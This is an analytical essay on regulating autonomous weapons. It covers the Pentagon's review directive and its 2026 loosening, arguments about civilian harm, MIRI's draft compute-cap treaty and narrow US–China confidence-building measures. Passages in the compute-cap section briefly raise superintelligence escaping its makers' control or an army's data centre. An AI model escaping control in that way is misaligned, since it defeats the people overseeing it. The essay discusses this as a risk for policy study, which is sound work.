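2. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. They look at the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review.
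3. Developers test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who tries to defeat it.
4. Before fielding, senior officials decide again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. By then the lawyers must have finished a full review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, so a drone with terminal guidance can qualify. Another covers supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend staffed bases and vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects. A third covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

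The central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness is partly deliberate. American diplomats told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgement suits every situation. An operator may exercise enough judgement by switching on a gun that shoots down missiles at the right time, but a strike in a town would normally require a person to consider each target. This is sensible as far as it goes, but the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate, so even a weapon that hunts people could pass if the senior officials approved it.

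The Defense Department's own account of the 2023 revision, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), describes the directive's core as unchanged. To Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, the revision seemed designed to make it easier to bring these weapons into the arsenal. Both could be right, since a clearer approval process helps those seeking approval even if the core rules are unchanged.

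### American policy since 2025

The text of the directive did not change in 2025, but it came under pressure in 2026, initially through contracts. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its ban on use in fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk", according to Varella. OpenAI then reached an agreement whose reported wording bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The strength of this limit depends on the policy in force at the time. The 2023 directive refers to human judgement, so it is unclear whether it "requires human control" in the contract's sense.

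In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a chapter on future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The chapter says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future.

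President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requires a yearly review. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI but does not state which safeguards should stay, and it accuses earlier administrations of slowing adoption with "undue bureaucracy". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a modest update of the definitions. The deadline fell in early September, and late that month Segye Ilbo reported that the new directive was still not public.

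Hegseth meanwhile shortened legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. His memorandum of 28 September requires lawyers to finish them "generally within 10 days" of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Ten days may well be enough to review a weapon whose targets carry no people, but that limit would be much harder to defend for software that has to recognise infantry, which the memorandum does not cover.

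Two days later Hegseth set the department on a path to creating an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, with an acquisition process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Liang reports that the administration has also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds. That office would have to produce much of the evidence a serious review depends on.

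Congress may move in the opposite direction. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the directive's review process into law. It would require ways to intervene in or stop an attack, records of why a system selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version is less detailed and defers more to the department. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal behind the Senate text, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). That improves the bill's chances of becoming law.

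### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war better than human soldiers in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait to be sure of a target when a frightened soldier would shoot, and it doesn't get angry when a friend dies. It may also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin cited the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

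Arkin thought that robots might eventually do better than soldiers in limited settings, though he did not claim that those of his day could. He supported a moratorium until they met that standard. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban could be harmful if the technology turned out to reduce civilian deaths. Governments now tend to claim this benefit with fewer conditions. NSPM-11 asserts that AI, when adopted appropriately, can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but it offers no evidence.

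"Precise" may mean that a weapon hits the object chosen for it, or that it chooses the right object. A weapon can do the first and still fail at the second. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, and the interceptor flew accurately to the aircraft and killed both airmen.

Choosing targets correctly is harder than a good test score suggests. Suppose an autonomous weapon searches an area with 100 military vehicles and 1,900 civilian ones. Its software recognises 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 5 percent of the civilian ones as military, so it marks 95 of each. If the weapon attacks everything it marks and never misses, half the vehicles it hits are civilian, even though its software classifies 95 percent of all vehicles correctly. Human observers also make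 mistakes, and the same arithmetic applies to them, so the example does not show that people would do better. A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to performance in battle unless the test had the same mix of objects as the battlefield.

A fair test would give autonomous weapons and human crews the same search task. It would include civilian traffic, decoys, surrendering soldiers and many scenes in which the right decision is not to fire. Testers would count wrongful attacks per search as well as hits per shot. Combat data could also be used if an army disclosed what its autonomous and human-controlled weapons had struck under similar conditions.

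The available evidence falls well short of this. Arkin tested his "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks, in simulations that gave it much of the information it needed about the scene. The long record of the Phalanx and similar guns concerns missiles and aircraft, which are easier to tell from civilians than infantry are. According to Ukrainian reports, terminal guidance helps more drones reach their targets, but a pilot has usually already chosen those targets.

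In the war with Iran, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Segye Ilbo. That figure measures speed and does not show how many of the targets were correct. The Pentagon is investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside a naval base in Minab, but the Bloomberg report does not say whether AI played a part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the contract dispute that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He was speaking about general-purpose models, so his remark does not settle how well narrow recognition software performs.

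The precision argument is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, and it is strongest for targets such as radars and warships. But the ICRC's proposed treaty would still allow autonomous weapons to attack those. The argument would count against the treaty's ban on targeting people only if its defenders showed that the software can recognise surrender and injury at least as well as soldiers do. They have the least evidence for this. If such evidence appeared later, states could amend the treaty, although that would be slow under a consensus rule.

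### Can a rival trust a national review?

Even a careful national review has a weakness as arms control, because other countries can't check it. Suppose a Russian general learns that the Pentagon has approved a swarm of autonomous drones. He can't read the legal review or the test results, and the word "appropriate" sets no fixed limit he could check. He would probably assume the worst and ask for a swarm of his own. The White House reasons in much the same way about its competitors. In NSPM-11, it accuses them of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", although Russia also says at the Geneva talks that it accepts the need for human control.

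Defenders of national rules can reply that a treaty would not remove the problem. Unless the parties also agreed on inspections, national officials would apply the treaty using the same lawyers and the same secret test data. National rules can also be stricter than anything rivals would agree to. The Washington Post noted that the 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some that negotiators reportedly deleted in Geneva. And armies have their own reasons to test these weapons, because one that misidentifies targets may fire on their own troops.

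This is a good answer if the aim is to make one army behave better, but it gives a rival less reassurance. An army has less interest in protecting the other side's civilians than in protecting its own soldiers. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposes would help a little, but each government would choose what to disclose, and Türkiye has already ruled out any duty to share code or training data.

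The other half of the objection is that a government can loosen its own rules unilaterally. Defenders answer that a legislature can write the rules into law, as the Senate bill would, and that states can leave treaties too. But leaving a treaty takes longer than rewriting a directive, which a defense secretary can do at any time, even during a war, without telling anyone abroad. A party that withdraws from the CCW must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

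## The case for limiting advanced AI itself

A weapons treaty and a national directive apply to a weapon that somebody has already decided to build. A third group wants governments to act much earlier, by limiting how capable general-purpose AI becomes. Most of its members worry less about drones than about superintelligence, AI that would be substantially better than people at all mental tasks and that its makers might be unable to control. But they argue that a halt would also lower the danger of war, and the Pentagon now buys models from the same companies as everyone else.

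The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft agreement of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

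### The terms of the draft agreement

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a large body of data. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. A legal limit expressed in FLOP is called a compute threshold, and the draft sets several.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to a week |
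| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |

Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips designed for AI data centres, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took three times the maximum permitted computation. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models over the limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train them much further.

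A developer in the middle band would have to give a new Coalition Technical Body all its training code, an estimate of the FLOP the training run would use, and supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The United States and China would form the agreement's first Executive Council, and each would have a veto.

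Without control over chips, a government could break the limit before anyone noticed, because 100,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. The draft therefore requires states to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at declared sites that others can monitor. Inspectors would also have the hard problem of finding out what the chips are doing. States would have 120 days to register these clusters, although the smallest are expected to take two years to find, according to an appendix. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

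Chip controls would not be enough either, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would have to report, could achieve what takes 10^24 today. So the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them.

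Enforcement starts with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If these fail, a member may sabotage an AI project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that never joined. The other members agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 presents force as a last resort and says that inspections and a dispute procedure are meant to prevent its use.

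### Why count computation?

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. A developer can estimate the training FLOP in advance. A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute than a verbal description, and the commentary cites the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties, but it doesn't prohibit the training.

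Negotiators in Geneva have argued for years over what counts as an autonomous weapon. A limit on training compute would spare them from having to define a weapon, a target or human control. The drawback is that a FLOP count does not distinguish between uses. The draft applies the same threshold to software that recognises tanks and software that recognises tumours, and requires no approval for either if training it takes less than 10^22 FLOP.

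A limit on training compute needs careful wording because developers can do the arithmetic in more or less precise formats. The MIRI draft counts operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total, so that developers gain nothing by switching format. An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition would exclude most of the arithmetic in current training runs, which use less precise formats.

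### What the draft says about armies and weapons

The MIRI draft does not mention autonomous weapons, but it contains no exemption for armed forces. Each state promises not to conduct prohibited training itself and to stop everyone under its jurisdiction from conducting it. The ban therefore covers defence ministries as well as companies. Armed forces could not excuse a prohibited model by saying it was only for planning supply convoys, because under the definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Members may use force against such attempts.

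The technical body may vary its checks according to how sensitive a site is, so military sites can have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. According to the commentary, militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which exceed the 16-chip limit for reasons unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues still want proof that nobody is doing dangerous AI work there. They acknowledge that unequal treatment could look unfair and that spying inside military facilities may not be feasible, which is one reason for offering whistleblowers protection and asylum.

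The list of permitted activities affects weapons more directly. The technical body may grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. The draft lists research on particular applications, including "robotics for specific tasks", as "permitted and encouraged". The commentary says the definition of AI should not cover "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition systems".

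Image recognition is safe in the sense that it will not turn into a superintelligence, but an autonomous weapon may use it to find targets. The draft would not stop an army from putting permitted recognition software on a permitted robot and arming it.

Armies could also keep using the general-purpose models they already have, because the limits apply to training, not use. They could adapt those models to military data without telling anyone if the extra training stayed below 10^22 FLOP, and with approval if it took between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

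An appendix on how states might work towards the agreement comes closest to rules on military use. In its first stage, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for certain purposes and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The second promise would build on their 2024 understanding about AI and nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues do not specify the prohibited purposes, and they call the sequence of stages a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

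### Could a halt make war less likely?

Although superintelligence is their main concern, Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also be effective against "geopolitical destabilization" and the misuse of powerful AI. Most large-scale risks, in their account, come from AI becoming a more capable tool. Some new capabilities could undermine deterrence. For example, a country that learned to locate the submarines its enemy would use to retaliate might be tempted to strike first, and the enemy might be tempted to strike before that. Other capabilities would help malicious groups carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. If these dangers grow with AI's capabilities, stopping that growth keeps them from getting worse, no matter who would have exploited the new capabilities.

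They find the usual remedy, better defences, inadequate because some technologies favour the attacker. Even when defence would win in the end, attackers may be able to use a new capability before defenders repair the weaknesses it exposes. People who do not fear losing control of AI might therefore still support a halt.

The reasoning is plausible for dangers that depend on future models. The agreement would do much less about present ones, because the draft aims to preserve access to current AI, and drones that can already hunt infantry could still do so. The enforcement clauses also create a new danger. Members may have agreed to tolerate an airstrike on a data centre, but a country outside the agreement has not, and it may retaliate. Whether a halt would make the world more stable overall depends on how often members would need to use force, which Scher and colleagues do not estimate.

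### Do other proposals cover military programmes?

Miotti, writing at the AI company Conjecture, answers this most clearly. His treaty would oblige states to prohibit "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. It would affect armies far more than the MIRI draft would, because they would have to give up the large models they already use. This would be difficult to enforce because developers have released many such models for anyone to download. For that reason, Scher and colleagues limit only the further training of old models.

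Another of Miotti's clauses bans "highly dangerous" AI for civilian or military purposes, regardless of how much computation went into it. Under his definitions, any AI system that poses severe risks to national security is dangerous, and robots count as AI. A lawyer could argue that the clause covers a swarm designed for mass killing. But it might also cover any weapon effective enough to worry a neighbouring country, so governments would probably insist on narrowing it. Miotti also requires good-faith negotiations to end an AI arms race, in language close to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race.

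MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same thresholds and also binds governments, but a council of fifteen states would have to approve each exception by a two-thirds majority. Under the November 2025 draft, the director-general can grant an exception unless the United States or China objects, and those two countries can amend the agreement between themselves as long as they remain the only council members. If both wanted to exempt their military programmes under that draft, no other country could prevent it.

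Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a similar cap as given and asks how it should end. He imagines the NATO countries and China have signed, and lists "military AI and failure of mutual deterrence" among the risks they might want to reduce. He does not propose separate rules for armies. His recommended agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out when to relax the limits. The conditions for relaxing them would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic societal developments. This shorter list omits military AI, so the members might raise the cap while the military danger was as great as before.

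Finke would also make leaving the agreement easier. He suggests four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, based on how quickly a rival outside the agreement could build a large data centre. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A defence ministry would prefer Finke's terms, because under MIRI's the state would lose the computers it wanted to use after leaving.

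The companies have been less specific. Finke reports that in a dialogue at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but had doubts about whether an international agreement was feasible. Their preference falls short of a rule and leaves open whether governments would slow their own military projects. The public statement on superintelligence of late 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed according to Scher and colleagues, is firmer. It calls for a prohibition, with no military exception, until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

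### How the limits could restrain weapons

The best argument that a cap would restrain weapons rests on armies' use of general-purpose AI in the work surrounding an attack, so it holds even if drones don't need enormous models on board. American forces, for example, used a chatbot to identify targets in the war with Iran. Better models could interpret more surveillance, write and test the control software for weapons, and coordinate larger numbers of them. They might also take over tasks that officers still rely on people to do. If nobody may train such models, no army gets them, including the armies of states that would veto a weapons treaty.

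Timing is another reason for a cap. It is easier to forgo a capability that no army has yet than to give up one that soldiers depend on. A halt would also keep the most capable models from advancing much during the Geneva talks.

The chip rules might affect weapons more than the training limits do. The MIRI draft's definition of AI chips includes NPUs, the small processors that run recognition software in phones and can do the same in a drone. The draft restricts research on more efficient AI chips only if it would advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, so work on a low-power chip for drones might be allowed. Members also could not sell chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, even those unrelated to AI, to countries outside the agreement unless the technical body authorised it. This rule covers the main processors of modern phones, and an arms manufacturer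 in a non-member country could struggle to obtain parts. The Geneva negotiators, by contrast, dropped even their clause on transferring finished weapons.

These limits would slow the improvement of weapons more than restrict the weapons themselves. They would also work only to the extent that military progress comes from the largest models, so the cap would barely affect an army that trains small, specialised models for its drones.

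### Would governments insist on a military exemption?

Under the MIRI draft, an air force that wanted to train a mid-sized model on its own radar recordings would have to submit its code, give the technical body supervised access to the recordings, and have a Chinese inspector sign the approval. (The commentary mentions classified data among the material the body's staff must protect.) Türkiye ruled out any such duty even under the non-binding Geneva text. The United States would be unlikely to accept one either, since its president has ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

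Fear of falling behind would add to the resistance. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That would leave military leaders who suspected China of cheating little time to find out.

Existing AI law suggests the same. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence. Governments wanted their militaries left out even though both require far less of governments than the MIRI draft does.

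Supporters of a limit reply that a military exemption would defeat the purpose of the agreement. A superintelligence that escaped from an army's data centre would be no safer than one that escaped from a company's. AI companies could also continue their work under defence contracts, and each government would assume that the other side's companies were doing so. A government frightened enough to sign would therefore have good reason to refuse an exemption for itself as well as its rival. There is some precedent for such restraint. Finke notes that in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the United States and the Soviet Union both gave up a potential military advantage by limiting their missile defences, although the United States withdrew thirty years later.

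How much a cap on advanced AI would limit autonomous weapons depends largely on why governments sign it. If they fear superintelligence, they will probably include their armies' largest models. If they have milder concerns, such as unemployment or cybercrime, they will probably exempt defence, and the cap will affect weapons only by leaving armies with fewer new commercial models to buy.

An exemption may be less necessary because the draft doesn't address weapons. A defence ministry could sign it and keep its drones, robots and recognition software, as well as the chatbots it already uses. It would lose only the right to train very large models and some of its secrecy. A general might accept those losses, but the agreement offers little to someone who mainly wants to restrain autonomous weapons, unless future weapons need the models it forbids.

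## The case for narrow agreements between rival powers

Some American defence analysts think that states that want autonomous weapons will not consent to a treaty on them, and that governments will not let foreign inspectors into their data centres, which a cap on advanced AI would require. These analysts would prefer that the United States, China and Russia agree on a few specific rules that each could want even while preparing to fight the others.

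*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) makes the general case for narrow agreements. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. He and Megan Lamberth compared past attempts to limit weapons and concluded that success depends on whether limits are desirable and feasible. Limits are desirable if states want to keep a weapon from their enemies more than they want it themselves. They are feasible if the rule is clear, armies can obey it in combat, each side can tell whether the other is obeying, and only a few states need to join.

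A ban on all military AI would lack the clarity of a ban on all poison gas, because people disagree about what counts as AI. Scharre and Lamberth say it would be like states in the late nineteenth century promising to fight without industrial technology. States did limit some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and might likewise limit some uses of AI. They argue that armies keep to such limits in wartime because they fear reprisals rather than foreign disapproval.

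In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, Scharre (2024) applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He considered a complete ban unlikely because governments would not give up a weapon of unknown value to prevent uncertain harms. Like Singapore, he also thought a ban would mean little without the major military powers. Armies have since learned more about how the weapons can help them, which probably makes a complete ban even less likely.

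### Confidence-building measures

Many of the proposed rules are confidence-building measures, which states take, alone or together, to make an unintended war less likely. These rules would not reduce anyone's arsenal. States might exchange information, announce military movements, admit observers or agree on how their forces should behave when they meet. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures for much of the Cold War.

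Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney proposed confidence-building measures for military AI in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, then developed a longer list with Scharre in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Horowitz and Scharre worry mainly about accidents. A naval officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous ship does what its programmers specified, even in a situation they never imagined.

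In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it. They present confidence-building measures as the other available tool. Research on these measures started late. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop on measures for uncrewed systems, where one participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined.

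### Human control of nuclear launch

The simplest rule that rival powers could agree on is that a human must make every decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would forbid a computer from launching automatically when its sensors indicate an attack. Each side would want the other to obey, because a false alarm in one country's computers could trigger a launch that destroys cities in the other.

Some governments may still want automation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. According to Scharre, its sensors would look for signs of a nuclear strike, and if the leaders did not respond, it would transfer launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a bunker. Russian officials said in 2018 that the system still worked. Russia could argue that Perimeter complies with the rule because an officer makes the final decision.

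Horowitz and Scharre admit that automatic retaliation can make sense, because a government that is certain of striking back has less reason to rush to launch after an ambiguous warning. Giving up that certainty could therefore make a crisis more dangerous. A rule against automatic retaliation would appeal least to a country that doubts its weapons or leaders would survive a first strike.

Outsiders cannot see how a launch system works, so a state could cheat. Horowitz and Scharre think this would do the other parties little harm, since most states would sign only if the rule matched their existing plans. Such a rule would mostly confirm current practice, but it could still discourage a later government from automating its forces.

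They also propose a ban on placing nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed aircraft, submarines and other craft that are meant to return. Missiles and torpedoes would remain legal. As far as they knew in 2021, no country had nuclear-armed craft of this kind in service, so no military would have had to give any up.

### Encounters between uncrewed craft

In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised to follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks on each other. Horowitz and Scharre want a similar agreement for autonomous craft.

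In March 2023, a Russian fighter interfered with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. People were controlling the Reaper remotely, so a human decided how to respond. An autonomous drone programmed to retaliate would have done so without anyone deciding to risk a war with Russia.

A narrow agreement between rival powers could forbid autonomous craft from firing first and keep them out of certain disputed areas. It could also require markings that show how autonomous a craft is, advance notice of deployments and a hotline for incidents. Tom Shugart, who studies naval warfare, developed the idea for the United States and China in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). He proposes that each side provide radio frequencies for contacting its uncrewed craft and promise not to blind the other's navigation sensors.

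Shugart's rules cover both remotely piloted and autonomous craft, because an observer usually can't tell them apart. An observer can see a craft's position, speed, lights and signals. The two governments therefore wouldn't have to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and each could watch for violations with its own radar and cameras.

Both countries have reason to want this. Chinese military doctrine stresses "effective control" in a crisis, and in 2020 Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, called for measures based on the 1972 agreement. But Shugart also observes that Beijing treats military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, so they tend to stop when they are most useful.

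The record of similar agreements is mixed. The 1972 agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe, though Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. In 2014, the United States and China signed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous incidents continued. China and India agreed to limit weapons along their border, but their soldiers still killed one another there in 2020. Shugart suggests that those agreements may have prevented more deaths, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

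Such rules work best at preventing accidents, which neither side wants. Shugart doubts that they would have stopped the Russian pilot, who interfered with the Reaper deliberately. Shugart's own proposal lets either government suspend everything except the nuclear provisions at any time. The rules also wouldn't restrain autonomous weapons in war, since a drone boat could follow them in peacetime and still sink a ship once fighting began.

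### Notice of tests

A large trial of armed drones near a border could look like the start of an attack. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of their long-range ballistic missiles in advance. Rivals could do the same for major trials of autonomous craft. This rule would forbid only unannounced trials, and each side would benefit from knowing when it does not need to prepare a defense.

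Horowitz and Scharre propose that armies publish how they test AI systems without revealing what the systems can do. An army that suspects its rival of skipping tests may skip its own to avoid falling behind, and publication could reduce that suspicion. But a rival that learns to test properly will have weapons that work better. A government would have to decide whether it fears reliable enemy weapons more than unreliable ones.

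### Anti-personnel swarms

In his article, Scharre also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, similar to the treaty ban the ICRC wants. He believes their potential harm far exceeds their military value. If he is right, the ban meets his test of desirability, because each army would lose little and its soldiers would be safer.

Scharre and the ICRC differ here mainly over how to get the ban. Scharre would accept it on its own, through any forum or group of states that could agree on it.

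A still narrower rule would prohibit only swarms of small drones that hunt people. Rival governments might want it because any of them could be attacked by such a swarm. But an autonomous drone can look identical to a piloted one. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms could ban all armed small drones, whatever their software. They point out that Cold War treaties banned or limited whole classes of missiles because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.

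A ban that also covered small piloted drones would be easier to check, but it would hardly be narrow. Russia and Ukraine both rely on these drones, and neither is likely to give them up to prevent a swarm that its enemy may never build. A ban on autonomous swarms alone would require them to give up less, but each would have to trust what the other said about its software.

### Transfers to armed groups

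States could also promise not to give or sell autonomous weapons to insurgents, militias and terrorists. Most governments have such enemies, so each would benefit if the others kept the promise. Armed groups already fly drones in many countries, and Shugart notes that more of them are acquiring uncrewed boats and underwater craft.

However, governments also arm groups that fight their rivals, and they may not want to stop. A government could apply the rule to groups its rivals arm while calling the fighters it supports a legitimate army. The agreement would therefore need to define what counts as an armed group. Scharre and Lamberth think a wider rule against spreading AI technology itself would probably fail because the technology is already so widely available.

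### What states have agreed so far

The United States led more than 40 countries in endorsing the Political Declaration on military AI in late 2023. By February 2024 more than 50 countries had joined, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is voluntary and covers autonomous weapons along with other military AI. It recommends precautions such as adequate testing, but Scharre complains that it sets no meaningful limits on weapons that target people or on autonomy in nuclear operations.

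Governments have also met at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. China supported the call to action in The Hague but did not endorse the documents from the later summits. The United States did not endorse the 2026 document either. These documents set out principles for military AI in general, and none bans an autonomous weapon.

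The clearest understanding between rivals concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement does not provide for inspections or cover other autonomous weapons. It fits the case for narrow agreements well, since only two governments had to agree and neither had to scrap anything.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Only the White House uses President Trump's name for AI, "Super Intelligence", and neither quoted passage mentions weapons. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary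 Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi came closer to the subject of weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes. Bessent added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

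Bessent's words could describe a strict limit on autonomous weapons or almost none. If a human must take part in each decision to attack, neither country could use autonomous weapons, including some it already has. If a commander counts as "involved" by launching the weapon, almost nothing would change. The limit may also not cover a single drone strike, which might not count as a "major" action. Without a text that both governments accept, Bessent's account is weak evidence of a limit on autonomous weapons.

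Trump told the regional summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin the same day produced general language on nuclear risks but no detailed arms-control agreement.

### Do narrow rules legitimise the rest?

A supporter of a treaty could object that rules for using autonomous weapons make the weapons respectable. Once governments have agreed how armed drones should signal to one another, it is harder to argue that governments should not have such drones. Scharre accepts part of this objection, saying that one of his proposals would "legitimize" autonomous weapons that followed its rules. That proposal would require enough human involvement to judge whether an attack is lawful, and would set limits on area,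 time and targets.

Narrow agreements may also take the place of stronger ones. The United States offered the Political Declaration as an alternative to a ban. Shugart recommends that governments focus on confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because he thinks large-scale use of autonomous weapons at sea and in the air is probably inevitable. If enough officials believe him, they will stop trying to prevent such use. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warn that a vague code of conduct could weaken momentum for further cooperation.

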